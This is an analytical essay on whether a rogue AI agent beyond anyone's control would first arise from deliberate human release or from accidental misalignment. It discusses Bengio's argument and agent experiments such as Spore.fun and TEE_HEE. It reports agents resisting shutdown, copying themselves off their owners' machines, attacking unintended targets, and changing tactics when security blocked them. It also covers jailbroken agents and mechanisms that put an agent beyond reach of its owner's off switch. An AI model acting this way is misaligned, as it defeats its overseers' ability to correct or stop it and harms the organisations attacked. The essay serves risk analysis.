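# Would deliberate release bring dangerous rogue AI sooner than accidental misalignment?

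## What counts as a rogue AI, and the two ways one could arise

A rogue AI is an AI agent that keeps acting while no person or organisation can direct or stop it. Its makers could lose control of it by accident, because it behaves in ways they never intended, or somebody could release it on purpose. AI safety research has mostly concerned accidental loss of control. Some writers think deliberate release would come first, since it requires only a capable model and one person willing to release it, not an engineering failure. Whether they are right depends on facts about models, criminals and computer security, and on how one distinguishes accident, release and misuse. Writers differ widely on those distinctions.

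### Agents, weights and alignment

An AI agent is a program that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little human help. It may read email, browse the web, write code or operate other software (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, 2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) contrast agents with tools in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. A hammer or a toaster does nothing until somebody uses it for a purpose, whereas an agent takes a goal, such as winning a game or making a profit on the stock market, and works out the steps. They therefore worry that people could build agents with dangerous goals.

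A present-day agent is built around a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse customers, monitor how they use the model, and withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall the copies. A few companies usually hold the most capable models at any given date, known as frontier models.

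An AI system is misaligned if it does not reliably pursue what the people responsible for it intend. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives an extreme example in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions were vague about harm and humans are the main obstacle. However, even a badly misaligned system is not rogue while its owner can switch it off, and an agent that does exactly what its owner asked is rogue if the owner asked it to run forever and then destroyed the only means of stopping it.

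### Control or harm

Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system capable of catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone can stop it. Under this definition, a superintelligent system that acts without human approval inside a laboratory is already potentially rogue if its goals leave out human wellbeing, even if the staff can still cut the power. It is not rogue if the test is control. A clumsy agent that rents servers with stolen card numbers and that nobody can track down is rogue by the control test, but Bengio's definition excludes it because it could not hurt many people. What people fear is a dangerous rogue AI, one that nobody can stop and that could cause a catastrophe. Those two conditions might be met years apart.

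Bengio wanted to warn about what somebody might build, and a definition based on possible harm suits that purpose. To ask which route comes first, we need an event that we could in principle date, such as the end of control.

The definition of a rogue AI has unclear boundaries. An agent might be beyond its owner's control but could still be stopped by the company that hosts it, or by a government willing to shut down much of the internet. Somebody "can stop it" only if they have the means and could realistically use them. An agent might also be rogue for only a week, until the police find its servers. A single weak rogue agent is not loss of control, the state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down AI systems on a scale that matters.

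Some people object to calling any AI "rogue". In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law insists that only humans go rogue, and that headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest the companies could have done little. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly complained that the agents in one company's incident had done just what people told them to do. These objections seem right if "rogue" means that the software rebelled. But defining a rogue AI by loss of control makes no claim about its motives, just as a runaway lorry can be out of control without having rebelled against anyone.

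### Launch, accident and misuse

Suppose a criminal runs an AI agent that extorts money from hospitals. He picks the targets, collects the payments and can end the operation by shutting down a server. This is ordinary misuse, in which a person does harm with an AI system and keeps control of it.

Suppose instead that he copies the agent onto machines he can't access, leaves it money to pay for more, and deletes his own passwords. This is a deliberate launch, in which a person or group, the launcher, knowingly sets an agent running beyond anyone's control, including their own. A launch is deliberate if the launcher intends to give up control, whether they want mass death or believe that machines deserve freedom and expect no harm.

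In the accidental route, nobody deliberately gives up control of the AI. For example, a security firm might build the same agent to test hospitals' defences, and the agent might copy itself to outside machines because it is misaligned with the firm's intentions.

The harm to the hospitals could be identical in all three cases, but each depends on different conditions being met first. Misuse requires a capable model and a malicious person. The accidental route requires a capable model and a failure of training, containment, or both. A deliberate release requires a model good enough to operate without help, and a person who wants to release it.

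### Where earlier writers put the line

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify the routes to a malevolent AI. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts them by when a system becomes dangerous and by the cause. The table gives some of his examples, with "deployment" meaning the point at which developers put a system into use.

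| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Militaries build cyberweapons; an insider sabotages the code | Hackers reverse a system's goal; activists free an unsafe AI from a laboratory |
| By mistake | Bugs, or goals that clash with human values | The system misreads a command, or hidden faults surface |
| Environment | The AI arrives whole from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
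| Independently | A self-improving system acquires goals of its own as it grows | A superhuman system feigns good behaviour for years, then takes over |

Deliberate launch belongs in the top row of Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and activists freeing a laboratory's AI are a clear example. But the row also includes robot soldiers and cyberweapons under firm military command, because he classified systems by how they became dangerous, not by whether anyone still controlled them. The mixture is plainer in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks that took his taxonomy as its starting point. Its example for the cell that contains the freed laboratory AI is a person who generates fake news with a language model.

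Yampolskiy also concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type, because a malicious designer can include every unsafe feature that could otherwise arise by accident. This argument is about the worst system somebody could design, and it doesn't show when, or how often, anyone would have the skill to build it. It therefore can't establish whether deliberate or accidental rogue AI would come first.

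Hendrycks and colleagues instead classify the deliberate release of AI agents as "malicious use", alongside bioterrorism and propaganda. They reserve their chapter called "Rogue AIs" for systems that escape human control through flawed objectives, shifting goals or deception. A risk estimate based on that chapter would therefore omit deliberate releases, while one based on malicious use would combine them with crimes whose perpetrators stay in control throughout.

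In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) doubted that it helps much to sort AI disasters by who wanted the bad outcome. Under the usual categories, a disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if it resulted from an error and those in power did not want it. Grace imagined Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. It will make his firm thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, and the systems eventually pour all the resources of the universe into a host of flourishing twenty-first-century businesses. This sounds like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, and like misalignment because the strange values that won belonged to the machines. It may also have been an accident on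 the part of legislators, who left the choice to Bob. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

Her example is a serious problem for definitions based on desired outcomes, but less of one for definitions based on control. Bob did not set his system running beyond anyone's power to stop it. He bought a product that he could presumably cancel. Humans still lose control in her example, through millions of small purchases, though no one launched a rogue AI and no agent escaped. So people could lose control of AI without a rogue AI arising by either route.

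Ngo (2024) went further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. That may be sensible for many purposes, but the two routes to rogue AI depend on different events, and a forecaster who merges them cannot ask which would come first.

Another scheme sorts by intent to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and ask of each whether an intent to kill lay behind it. If so, they ask who held it: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Where a scenario fits several categories, it goes into the earliest on the list. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so that if someone means to kill only a few people and nearly everyone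 dies, the whole event counts as intentional. (Critch had already sorted AI risks by responsibility in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), which classifies them by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately.)

This tree puts deaths from deliberate launches in different categories. If a launcher tells an agent to kill and it does, the deaths fall under individuals, even if the agent later kills for reasons of its own, because individuals come before AI in the order. If a launcher frees an agent out of kindness and it then sets out to kill, the deaths fall under the AI itself. If it kills as a side effect of some other project, they count as unintentional. The launcher's act is the same in all three cases. Critch and Tsimerman's tree answers people who ask how AI could kill everyone, as they intended, but it doesn't show how many of those futures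 began with a deliberate release.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies rogue activity by what an agent does, regardless of the cause. An agent might break in, break out, escape fully, or infiltrate as an insider. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery, and breaking out means leaving the containment that a developer has placed around the agent. Sourbut writes that both have happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". On this account, there had been plenty of rogue activity by October 2026 but no full escape, the type closest to a rogue AI in the sense of an agent nobody can stop.

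Only the accidental route requires the AI to break out of containment. A launcher either never contains the agent or lets it out. Better containment in laboratories therefore protects against accidents but not against a launcher who already has the weights, though it may help keep launchers from getting them.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an owner tells an agent to earn money and never stop. While he controls its servers and accounts, the agent is under control, though his instruction is reckless. If he gives up that control, knowing what that means, he has deliberately released a rogue AI, however mundane its goal. But suppose he only meant "keep working through the night", and the agent moves itself to other machines so that nothing can interrupt it, and he finds that he cannot shut it down. This is the accidental route, because the agent resisted him as a subgoal of the task he gave it,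 and he never intended that. The law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire would call it a failure to specify limits and blame the owner, which can be true even though the outcome was an accident.

Cases of carelessness are harder to classify. A small firm might deploy an agent, lose interest, and leave it unwatched for a year. As long as the firm or its hosting company could still shut the agent down, it is merely neglected. If it has spread to places where nobody can shut it down, it belongs to the accidental route, because the firm did not knowingly put it beyond control and did not intend it to keep acting after its work was supposed to be finished. Some people would prefer to count gross negligence as deliberate, but that would make the deliberate route look more common, and earlier, without any change in the number of people who want to release an agent.

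If a criminal steals a frontier model's weights and runs them on his own machines, the agent is not rogue as long as he can switch it off. The developer has lost control and the public may be in serious danger, but this is misuse of a stolen model. But the thief could now release the agent deliberately or let it escape by mistake, and he already has the weights, which are the hardest thing for someone planning a deliberate release to get.

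The last case occurred several times in 2026, when AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents' hacking skills and some of the agents attacked real organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) stresses in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that nobody had specifically authorised those actions. That fits with the complaint in Fortune that agents were following orders, since they had been told to attack, though not to attack those targets. These events belong to the accidental route because nobody was trying to release anything. They also fall short of a rogue AI if the testers could still end the run, and IST accordingly places them at Level 2 of a graded scale of loss of control. They are evidence of how agents get past boundaries, but they don't show that an agent could survive with everyone trying to shut it down.

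### Two meanings of "earlier"

The claim that deliberate release would bring rogue AI "earlier" can mean two things. One is that a less capable model would be enough. Any rogue AI must reach the survival threshold, the capability at which an agent can keep itself running and copied without human help. An agent released deliberately needs only to reach this threshold. An agent that escapes by accident must also have some tendency that leads it to try to escape, and must get past the security around it. In this sense, the claim seems fairly plausible.

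The other meaning concerns calendar dates and applies to dangerous rogue AIs. The danger threshold is a higher bar, the level at which an agent could cause a catastrophe despite resistance. Models reach each new level first inside the companies that train them, so people willing to launch a rogue AI may have to wait for access. This wait is the access lag. For example, if a company's model crossed the danger threshold in January 2030 and no launcher could get an equally capable model until January 2031, a dangerous rogue AI could arise only by accident during those twelve months. A launcher inside the company, or one who stole the weights, would shorten the wait, perhaps to nothing.

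Bengio's essay uses both meanings a few paragraphs apart. He claims that somebody could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles behind superintelligence are known, which is a claim about capability. He then asks how long it would take before somebody did, and answers that the fastest route is for a person to build one on purpose. But he measures that time from when the method is already known, and he goes on to imagine it as public. If the method is public, the access lag is close to zero, so the deliberate route has no delay to make up.

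## The argument that a deliberate launch comes first

Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on 22 May 2023. In most of the essay, he tries to show, from assumptions he thinks few scientists would reject, that somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI. He claims in one sentence in the middle that a deliberate builder would get there fastest, and he doesn't defend this at length.

### Bengio's version

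He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it is more than computation. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it would have advantages that brains lack, such as running many copies that pool what each has learned and reading the whole internet.

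From these he derives three claims. The first is that somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own, because engineers already train goal-directed systems with rewards and lack only the intelligence. He adds that people could probably set the goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give the system a nefarious one. The second is that such a system would be potentially rogue, in his sense, unless its goals strictly included the wellbeing of humanity and the biosphere. The third, which follows from the first two, is that somebody could build a rogue one as soon as people know the principles behind superintelligence.

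Bengio considers two objections to his argument. The first is that a badly aligned superintelligence might not cause harm, and that engineers may learn to align AI well enough. He agrees, but replies that nobody knows how to do this yet, and that even a slight misalignment could do great harm if the AI is much more powerful than the people around it. The second is that people might never build a rogue AI even if they could. He accepts this too, but replies that people might build one in several ways, "intentionally or because they do not realize the consequences". This reply covers the deliberate and accidental routes together, so it gives no reason to expect one before the other.

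Under the heading "Genocidal Humans", he writes that "the fastest route to a rogue AI system" is for a person with the right skills and means to build one intentionally, with the explicit goal of destroying some or all of humanity. Anger, hatred and psychosis already lead some people to violence. In his view, the damage they do is limited because they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a global catastrophe. A public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means. He contrasts rogue AI with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise to build and destroys only one city or region.

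This explains why a deliberate builder is dangerous, but it doesn't show that he would be first. In the essay's opening summary, Bengio calls the same scenario the simplest "to understand", which is a different and better supported claim. We know much more about how people come to want to kill than about how a machine might come to harm people without being told to. Bengio describes the unintended routes as "broader and less well understood", so they could easily include a faster one.

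His claim also covers only superintelligent systems and people who want mass death. The genocidal builder he describes need not give up control. Someone who orders a superintelligence to kill a population but can still switch it off fits the passage, which is misuse rather than a deliberate launch. The scenario also assumes access to the technology. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio later proposed polling experts on whether someone would give a superhuman AI a catastrophic goal if a midsize company could afford to build one.

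### The argument for any capable agent

The argument doesn't need superintelligence or a wish to kill. An agent could keep itself running without being smarter than every human, and a person might free an AI out of sympathy for it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that simply unleashing powerful AIs could cause mass destruction even if nobody told them to harm anyone. Without Bengio's two hypotheses and his genocidal motive, the argument runs like this:

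1. A rogue AI needs enough capability to keep itself running without human help.
2. To arise by accident, it also needs to be misaligned, to escape, and to go uncaught by the people responsible for it.
3. To arise by launch, it needs only one more thing, a willing person with access to the model.
4. Once a capable model exists, such a person turns up promptly.
5. So a rogue AI appears as soon as capability allows, through a deliberate launch.

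Premises 2 and 3 have some support in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review whose first-named author is Bengio. According to the report, the usual loss-of-control scenarios require AI systems to have capabilities that could undermine human control and to use them, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault.

The following year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists three requirements: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. The environment includes the system's access to resources such as the internet and cloud computing, and its permission to take actions such as spending money or opening accounts. A careful developer tries to prevent the harmful propensity and limit the access, but someone deliberately launching a rogue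 agent could supply both in an afternoon by telling it what to do and giving it a funded account.

Still, a launch is harder than "only a willing person with access" suggests. Bengio himself says the person needs "the appropriate technical skills and means". Running a large model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company that doesn't check what its customers run, and the agent needs money or some way of getting it. All this is much easier than building the model, but not everyone willing to launch a rogue AI will be able to do it.

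### What follows, and what doesn't

A launcher with a capable model on his own machines can launch it today. The same model could also become rogue by accident, but only if it is misaligned, gets off his machines and evades him. All of that might also happen today, but not before the model is capable. So for this one model, the earliest possible launch comes no later than the earliest possible accident.

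This argument holds whatever the facts about AI turn out to be, but it shows only that a deliberate launch could happen at least as early as an accident. The launch could come strictly earlier only if the accident had to wait for a condition that the launch doesn't need. The argument also assumes that someone willing to launch the model already has access to it, which an accident doesn't require. A deliberate launch therefore replaces several conditions about machines and their overseers with this one.

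That matters once there is more than one model. For each model *i*, let *c* be the date it becomes capable enough, *a* the date by which misalignment, escape and failure to catch it have all come about, and *w* the date by which a willing person with the means has got hold of it. Then:

- first accident = the minimum over all models of max(*cᵢ*, *aᵢ*)
- first launch = the minimum over all models of max(*cᵢ*, *wᵢ*)

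If a launcher has every model by the time that model becomes capable, then *w* is never later than *c*, and the first launch comes no later than the first accident. But if launchers get access only after a lag, a laboratory's private model could cause the first accident in the meantime, and the first launch could involve a different model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the capability.

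How much a lag of that size matters depends on how accident-prone the laboratories are. Suppose that a sufficiently capable laboratory model has a 1% chance each month of escaping for good, and that a launcher acts on the very day he gets an equally capable model. With a lag of 3 months, there is a 3% chance that the accident comes first, and with a lag of 12 months, about 11%. If the monthly chance of escape is 10%, those figures rise to 27% and 72%. (These escape rates are made up, and a real one would probably change as models improved.)

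The argument that a deliberate launch comes first depends on a view about misalignment and security, though its appeal is that it seems to need no view about misalignment. It assumes that laboratories would probably get through the access lag, the period when they have capable models and outsiders don't, without an accident. Someone who thinks that capable models will almost always be misaligned and that containment is weak should expect the accident first, unless a launcher works inside a laboratory or steals a model from one.

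The argument is also weak in claiming that a willing person will turn up promptly. Even with no lag, an accident could come first if two years passed before anyone with the means wanted to launch an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* found limited evidence about how many people would be motivated to do it.

### Why solving alignment would not close the route

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They argue that developer-alignment is enough for control, since "a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable". If engineers could guarantee it, they would largely prevent rogue AI from arising by accident.

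A deliberate launch doesn't depend on accidental misalignment. If the launcher wants an agent that spreads and can't be stopped, an aligned agent will spread and try not to be stopped. Better alignment techniques would make such an agent more reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which favors agents that learn the goal their designers had in mind, acknowledges that a malicious user could use such methods for "aligning agents in a harmful way".

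An obedient agent can be beyond its owner's control if the owner tells it to "do this, and ignore everything I tell you afterwards". If he regrets the order a week later, the agent will still be doing what he originally intended. The *International AI Safety Report* describes nearly the same case, in which a person tells a system to resist interference and ignore later requests. Uuk and colleagues repeat Yampolskiy's puzzle that no system can fully follow the order "Disobey my orders", but the launcher's order doesn't have this problem because it applies only to later instructions.

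An obvious reply is that a model aligned with its developers would refuse the launcher, because developers don't want their models to help with murder. This reply is good but limited. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that alignment training will often lead an agent to refuse a malicious user. The launcher would then have to go elsewhere, perhaps to a model he runs himself, which the paper notes takes suitable hardware and technical skill.

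But the model's refusal has to hold against someone trying to break it. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the problem persists, and that in one 2025 study members of the public produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. It also says that the safeguards companies put on closed models don't work effectively on open-weight ones. And a launcher who retrains a model is in effect its developer, so any alignment would be with his intentions.

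"Solving alignment" therefore covers two different achievements. One is a technique for making an AI do what its makers intend. The other is getting everyone who has a capable model to make it refuse to be launched, which is mostly a political problem. Bengio asks how we could make sure everyone followed the rules, even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent systems. He proposes banning autonomy for powerful AI systems, backed by international treaties. He also proposes reducing poverty and injustice and providing better education and mental health care for everyone, so that fewer people want to kill. He rejects a global dictatorship with constant surveillance because he thinks it would focus on keeping its own power and wouldn't prevent rogue AI anyway.

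If engineers solved alignment in the first sense only, a deliberate launch would come first because the accidental route would be closed, but it would not happen any sooner. Someone optimistic about alignment could agree that the first rogue AI will be launched deliberately and still think it is decades away.

### Who else makes the claim

Other writers have mostly said that deliberate launch is possible, not that it would come first. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs", and stressed that where many people have access to a dangerous technology, one is enough to cause a disaster. This supports the idea that somebody will eventually launch a rogue AI deliberately, but they didn't compare the timing with that of an accident.

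The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to premise 3. It warns that without adequate safeguards, "a single motivated person in possession of a sufficiently capable AI system" may be able to cede control to it. This assumes the person already has the system, so it doesn't cover how long they would wait to get it. The report also notes that researchers had done little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control and had focused mostly on the unintentional kind.

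A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was more guarded on this point. It accepts that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine control, but it sees significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems that way. It calls misalignment "a more common concern", which describes how often experts worry about it, not whether it would happen sooner than deliberate release. Researchers may worry more about misalignment partly because it is the problem they know how to work on.

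*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the most urgent wording. It says loss of control could also come about through "deliberate decisions by humans to release highly agentic AI systems". It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, to show that existing agents can be highly autonomous and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It also reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The paper claims that the danger is near, but it doesn't rank deliberate release against accidental misalignment. An agent that earns money to keep itself running also isn't rogue if its owner can turn it off.

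Definitions of loss of control that leave out deliberate launches are more common than outright denials that such launches would come first. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as any risk that arises because people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. A deliberate launch could produce that. But the sources of risk listed in the definition include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, and not a person who releases the model. A company could work through that list carefully without considering who might release its model on purpose.

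Uuk and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate release, considering only cases in which no human intends to lose control. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, using models available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is supporting evidence but it has serious limitations. They did not estimate a probability.

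Their results still help in thinking about launches, because some of the properties matter much more to one route than to the other. An agent that escapes by accident may well have to deceive its developers, while one launched deliberately does not need to deceive its launcher, though it may have to hide from everyone else. Both need to be able to copy themselves and keep going. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. Autonomous replication had two, with conflicting results, and Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for it "speculative".

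## How soon someone would launch a capable agent

The case for an early launch assumes that someone will be willing to set a capable model loose soon after one exists. Many people want to do harmful or reckless things with AI agents, but most of those things are easier with an agent they can still redirect and switch off. The number of people willing to misuse an agent is therefore a poor guide to how many would launch one. Whether someone would launch one depends largely on their goal, which could be money, an advantage for their country, amusement or knowledge, freedom for the AI, or mass death.

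### Criminals and states

A thief who runs an agent wants the money it steals, and he wants to redirect the agent when a target stops yielding money or the police get close. If he can't redirect it, he may lose the proceeds and still go to prison for whatever it does next. Two criminal cases that came to light in November 2026 are consistent with this.

Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, published the first on 8 November and named it Operation Snowball. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a jailbroken agent (one whose user has bypassed its safety training) spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centres and cloud service. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash, and Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts. When security software blocked the agent, it changed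 its approach without being told to. The agent reported reaching subscribers' billing records and what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with any victim, or whether the agent had got into all 13 organisations.

The operator wrote little, and some messages amounted to "Go on". But the operator chose which part of the network to attack, put three machines off-limits, followed up on the agent's findings and sent the message "Stop", which would have been pointless if the operator had given up control. According to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said that the agent was not rogue and had done exactly what its operator set it up to do.

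The second case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Google's analysts found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which turned newly released software fixes into attacks on sites that had not yet installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying this happened "without a human in the loop for the first time". Still, a person had set the system up and labelled its access keys as belonging to a "pilot". Judging by the victims, that person was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not establish that the system's own attacks had produced it, gave no number of victims and named no operator.

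Google's public summary is titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, but in the full report Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Both can be true if the summary describes one stage of an attack and the forecast describes a whole intrusion.

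Both cases are misuse with a person in command. They are good evidence that criminals will hand days of work to an agent and check on it only occasionally, but not that criminals want to lose the ability to check. If anything, they bear more directly on the accidental route, because someone who strips out an agent's refusals and then checks on it only now and then is a poor overseer.

States have similar reasons to keep control, and more to lose from an agent that attacks the wrong country. According to Help Net Security, Google saw suspected China-linked espionage groups experimenting with automated attack tools, and found evidence that one was building its own. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these tools selectively, because they are fast but leave obvious traces. A spy agency that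 avoids noisy tools is unlikely to want an agent it can't recall.

A government that expects to lose a war, however, might want an agent that keeps attacking after the government's commanders are dead, or one that an enemy can't force the government to switch off. That would be a deliberate, well-resourced launch, but the activity Google described was espionage, which gives a state no such reason.

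### Curiosity and the missing off switch

Curious people have less to lose by giving up control, and they tend to act quickly. Auto-GPT, a program that made a language model pursue a goal in steps it chose itself, came out at the end of March 2023. Within about a week, somebody had used it to make ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity. It searched the web, posted threats on Twitter and harmed nobody. Bengio cited it in his FAQ that summer to illustrate, "as a joke for now", how easily someone could give an AI such a goal.

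Once the tool existed, it took about a week for someone to give the instruction. The joke was safe because the agent was plainly too weak to carry out the order, its maker could close the program, and the company that supplied the model could cut off access. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will quickly tell an agent to do something terrible when no harm can result. Presumably fewer people would give the same order to an agent that might succeed, and fewer still would then give up the means of stopping it.

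Some experimenters have tried to build agents that nobody can shut off, usually with blockchains and secure hardware. A blockchain is a shared record maintained by thousands of computers, so no single company can easily block a payment or halt a program that runs on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides a program's contents even from the owner of the machine. An agent running inside one can create its own passwords and keep them secret from the person who set it up.

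Nous Research, an AI developer, used this hardware in 2024 for TEE_HEE, an agent with sole ownership of its Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In *setting your pet rock free*, its builders write that they released it "into the digital wilderness". They complained that earlier agents on social media, such as Terminal of Truths, could not prove their autonomy. Sources give different reasons for the creation of Terminal of Truths. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that its creator, Andy Ayrey, conceived it as performance art, and that it obtained a $50,000 investment in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists it among agents that developers built to generate revenue.

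Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched a more ambitious experiment, Spore.fun, on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to rent the computing power it ran on. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself. Phala advertised agents that "evolve without human intervention".

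Hu and Rong followed Spore.fun for four months, reading 17,214 of the original agent's posts, tracing its transactions and interviewing two of the developers. The agents produced 13 offspring over the second to fifth generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original survived, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, which left the young agents short of money, and the developers made several rounds of repairs. The developers wanted the agents to look independent, and perhaps to study their independence, but they kept a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. The social media company X could also suspend the agents' accounts. Spore.fun therefore never produced a rogue AI by the test of control.

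Researchers were still building in this direction in 2026. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a community of agents running on their own budgets. The agents drew up a procedure called Escape Pod, which lets an encrypted copy of a member move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the member's host machine has died. The procedure seems meant as a precaution against breakdowns, but a machine that its owner has switched off is also dead, so it could undo a shutdown whether or not anyone designed it to.

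### Why someone might give up control for money

The paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that profit can favour agents without an owner, even though developers might worry that an agent they can't control will stop earning for them. Many of the risks to a working agent come from outside, when a platform suspends its account, limits its use or changes the rules. An agent that depends on no single platform survives these and should earn more in the long run.

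This is a good reason to build an agent that other people can't stop, but a weaker reason to give up one's own control, since a developer could spread an agent over many hosts and keep a private way to recall it. Trust might be a better commercial reason. People who put money into an agent's wallet will worry that the developer could empty it, so a developer who demonstrably can't touch the wallet may attract more of them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents whose keys nobody can extract, "its deployer included", and says that people set them up mostly to earn money. An owner who knowingly gave up every means of stopping their agent would be a launcher without malice. The paper also speculates about agents that carry on after their owners die. If the only person able to stop an agent dies without passing on the means, the result could also be an agent that no one can stop,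 even though nobody deliberately launched one.

Sources disagree about how far these agents are beyond control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* stresses how hard it is to stop anything on a blockchain. In 2016, halting one rogue program, The DAO, required a contested change to the rules of the entire network. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because operators may still be able to shut down its model or servers. A blockchain can protect an agent's money and keys, but the agent also needs a large model running somewhere, and if it rents one from a company, the company can cut it off. Help Net Security reports that a network of hijacked computers used stolen credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, then lost access when the credentials were revoked.

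The evidence therefore suggests that people willing to put a harmless-looking agent beyond most people's control are fairly easy to find. Some of them would attract little suspicion. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects some developers to release agents with their own wallets as open-ended experiments, and warns that the builders would be difficult to trace. An experimenter who expects to cause no harm and face no consequences has little reason to hold back, and may be wrong about the harm.

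People who believe that AI should be free would give up control on principle, without keeping a hidden off switch. Nous Research calls TEE_HEE a "free autonomous AI agent", but also compares it to a pet rock, which suggests a technical demonstration more than a moral cause. There is little evidence yet of how many people believe in freeing AI strongly enough to act on it. Their number may grow as agents become better company and more persuasive about their own wishes. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that truly "self-sovereign" agents, which pay for their own computing and which nobody can unplug, will exist "sooner or later". Its reasons are mostly about usefulness to businesses, which want agents that can manage money and work for long periods, so it gives little support to the idea that activists would get there first.

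### People who want mass death

Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible has a practical reason to launch an agent he can't switch off, because otherwise the police could arrest him and make him stop it. But while he is free, he would probably rather keep control so he can correct a first attempt, which may well fail. He might give up control only near the end, or arrange for the agent to continue if he disappears.

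The usual objection is that people who want mass death are rare and seldom competent. Planning a catastrophe takes patience, money, technical skill and the ability to keep a secret, and people with all of these usually have something to live for. On this view, if one person in a million wants mass death and one in a thousand of those could cause it, only about eight people alive today are both willing and able, and most of them will never get access to a frontier model.

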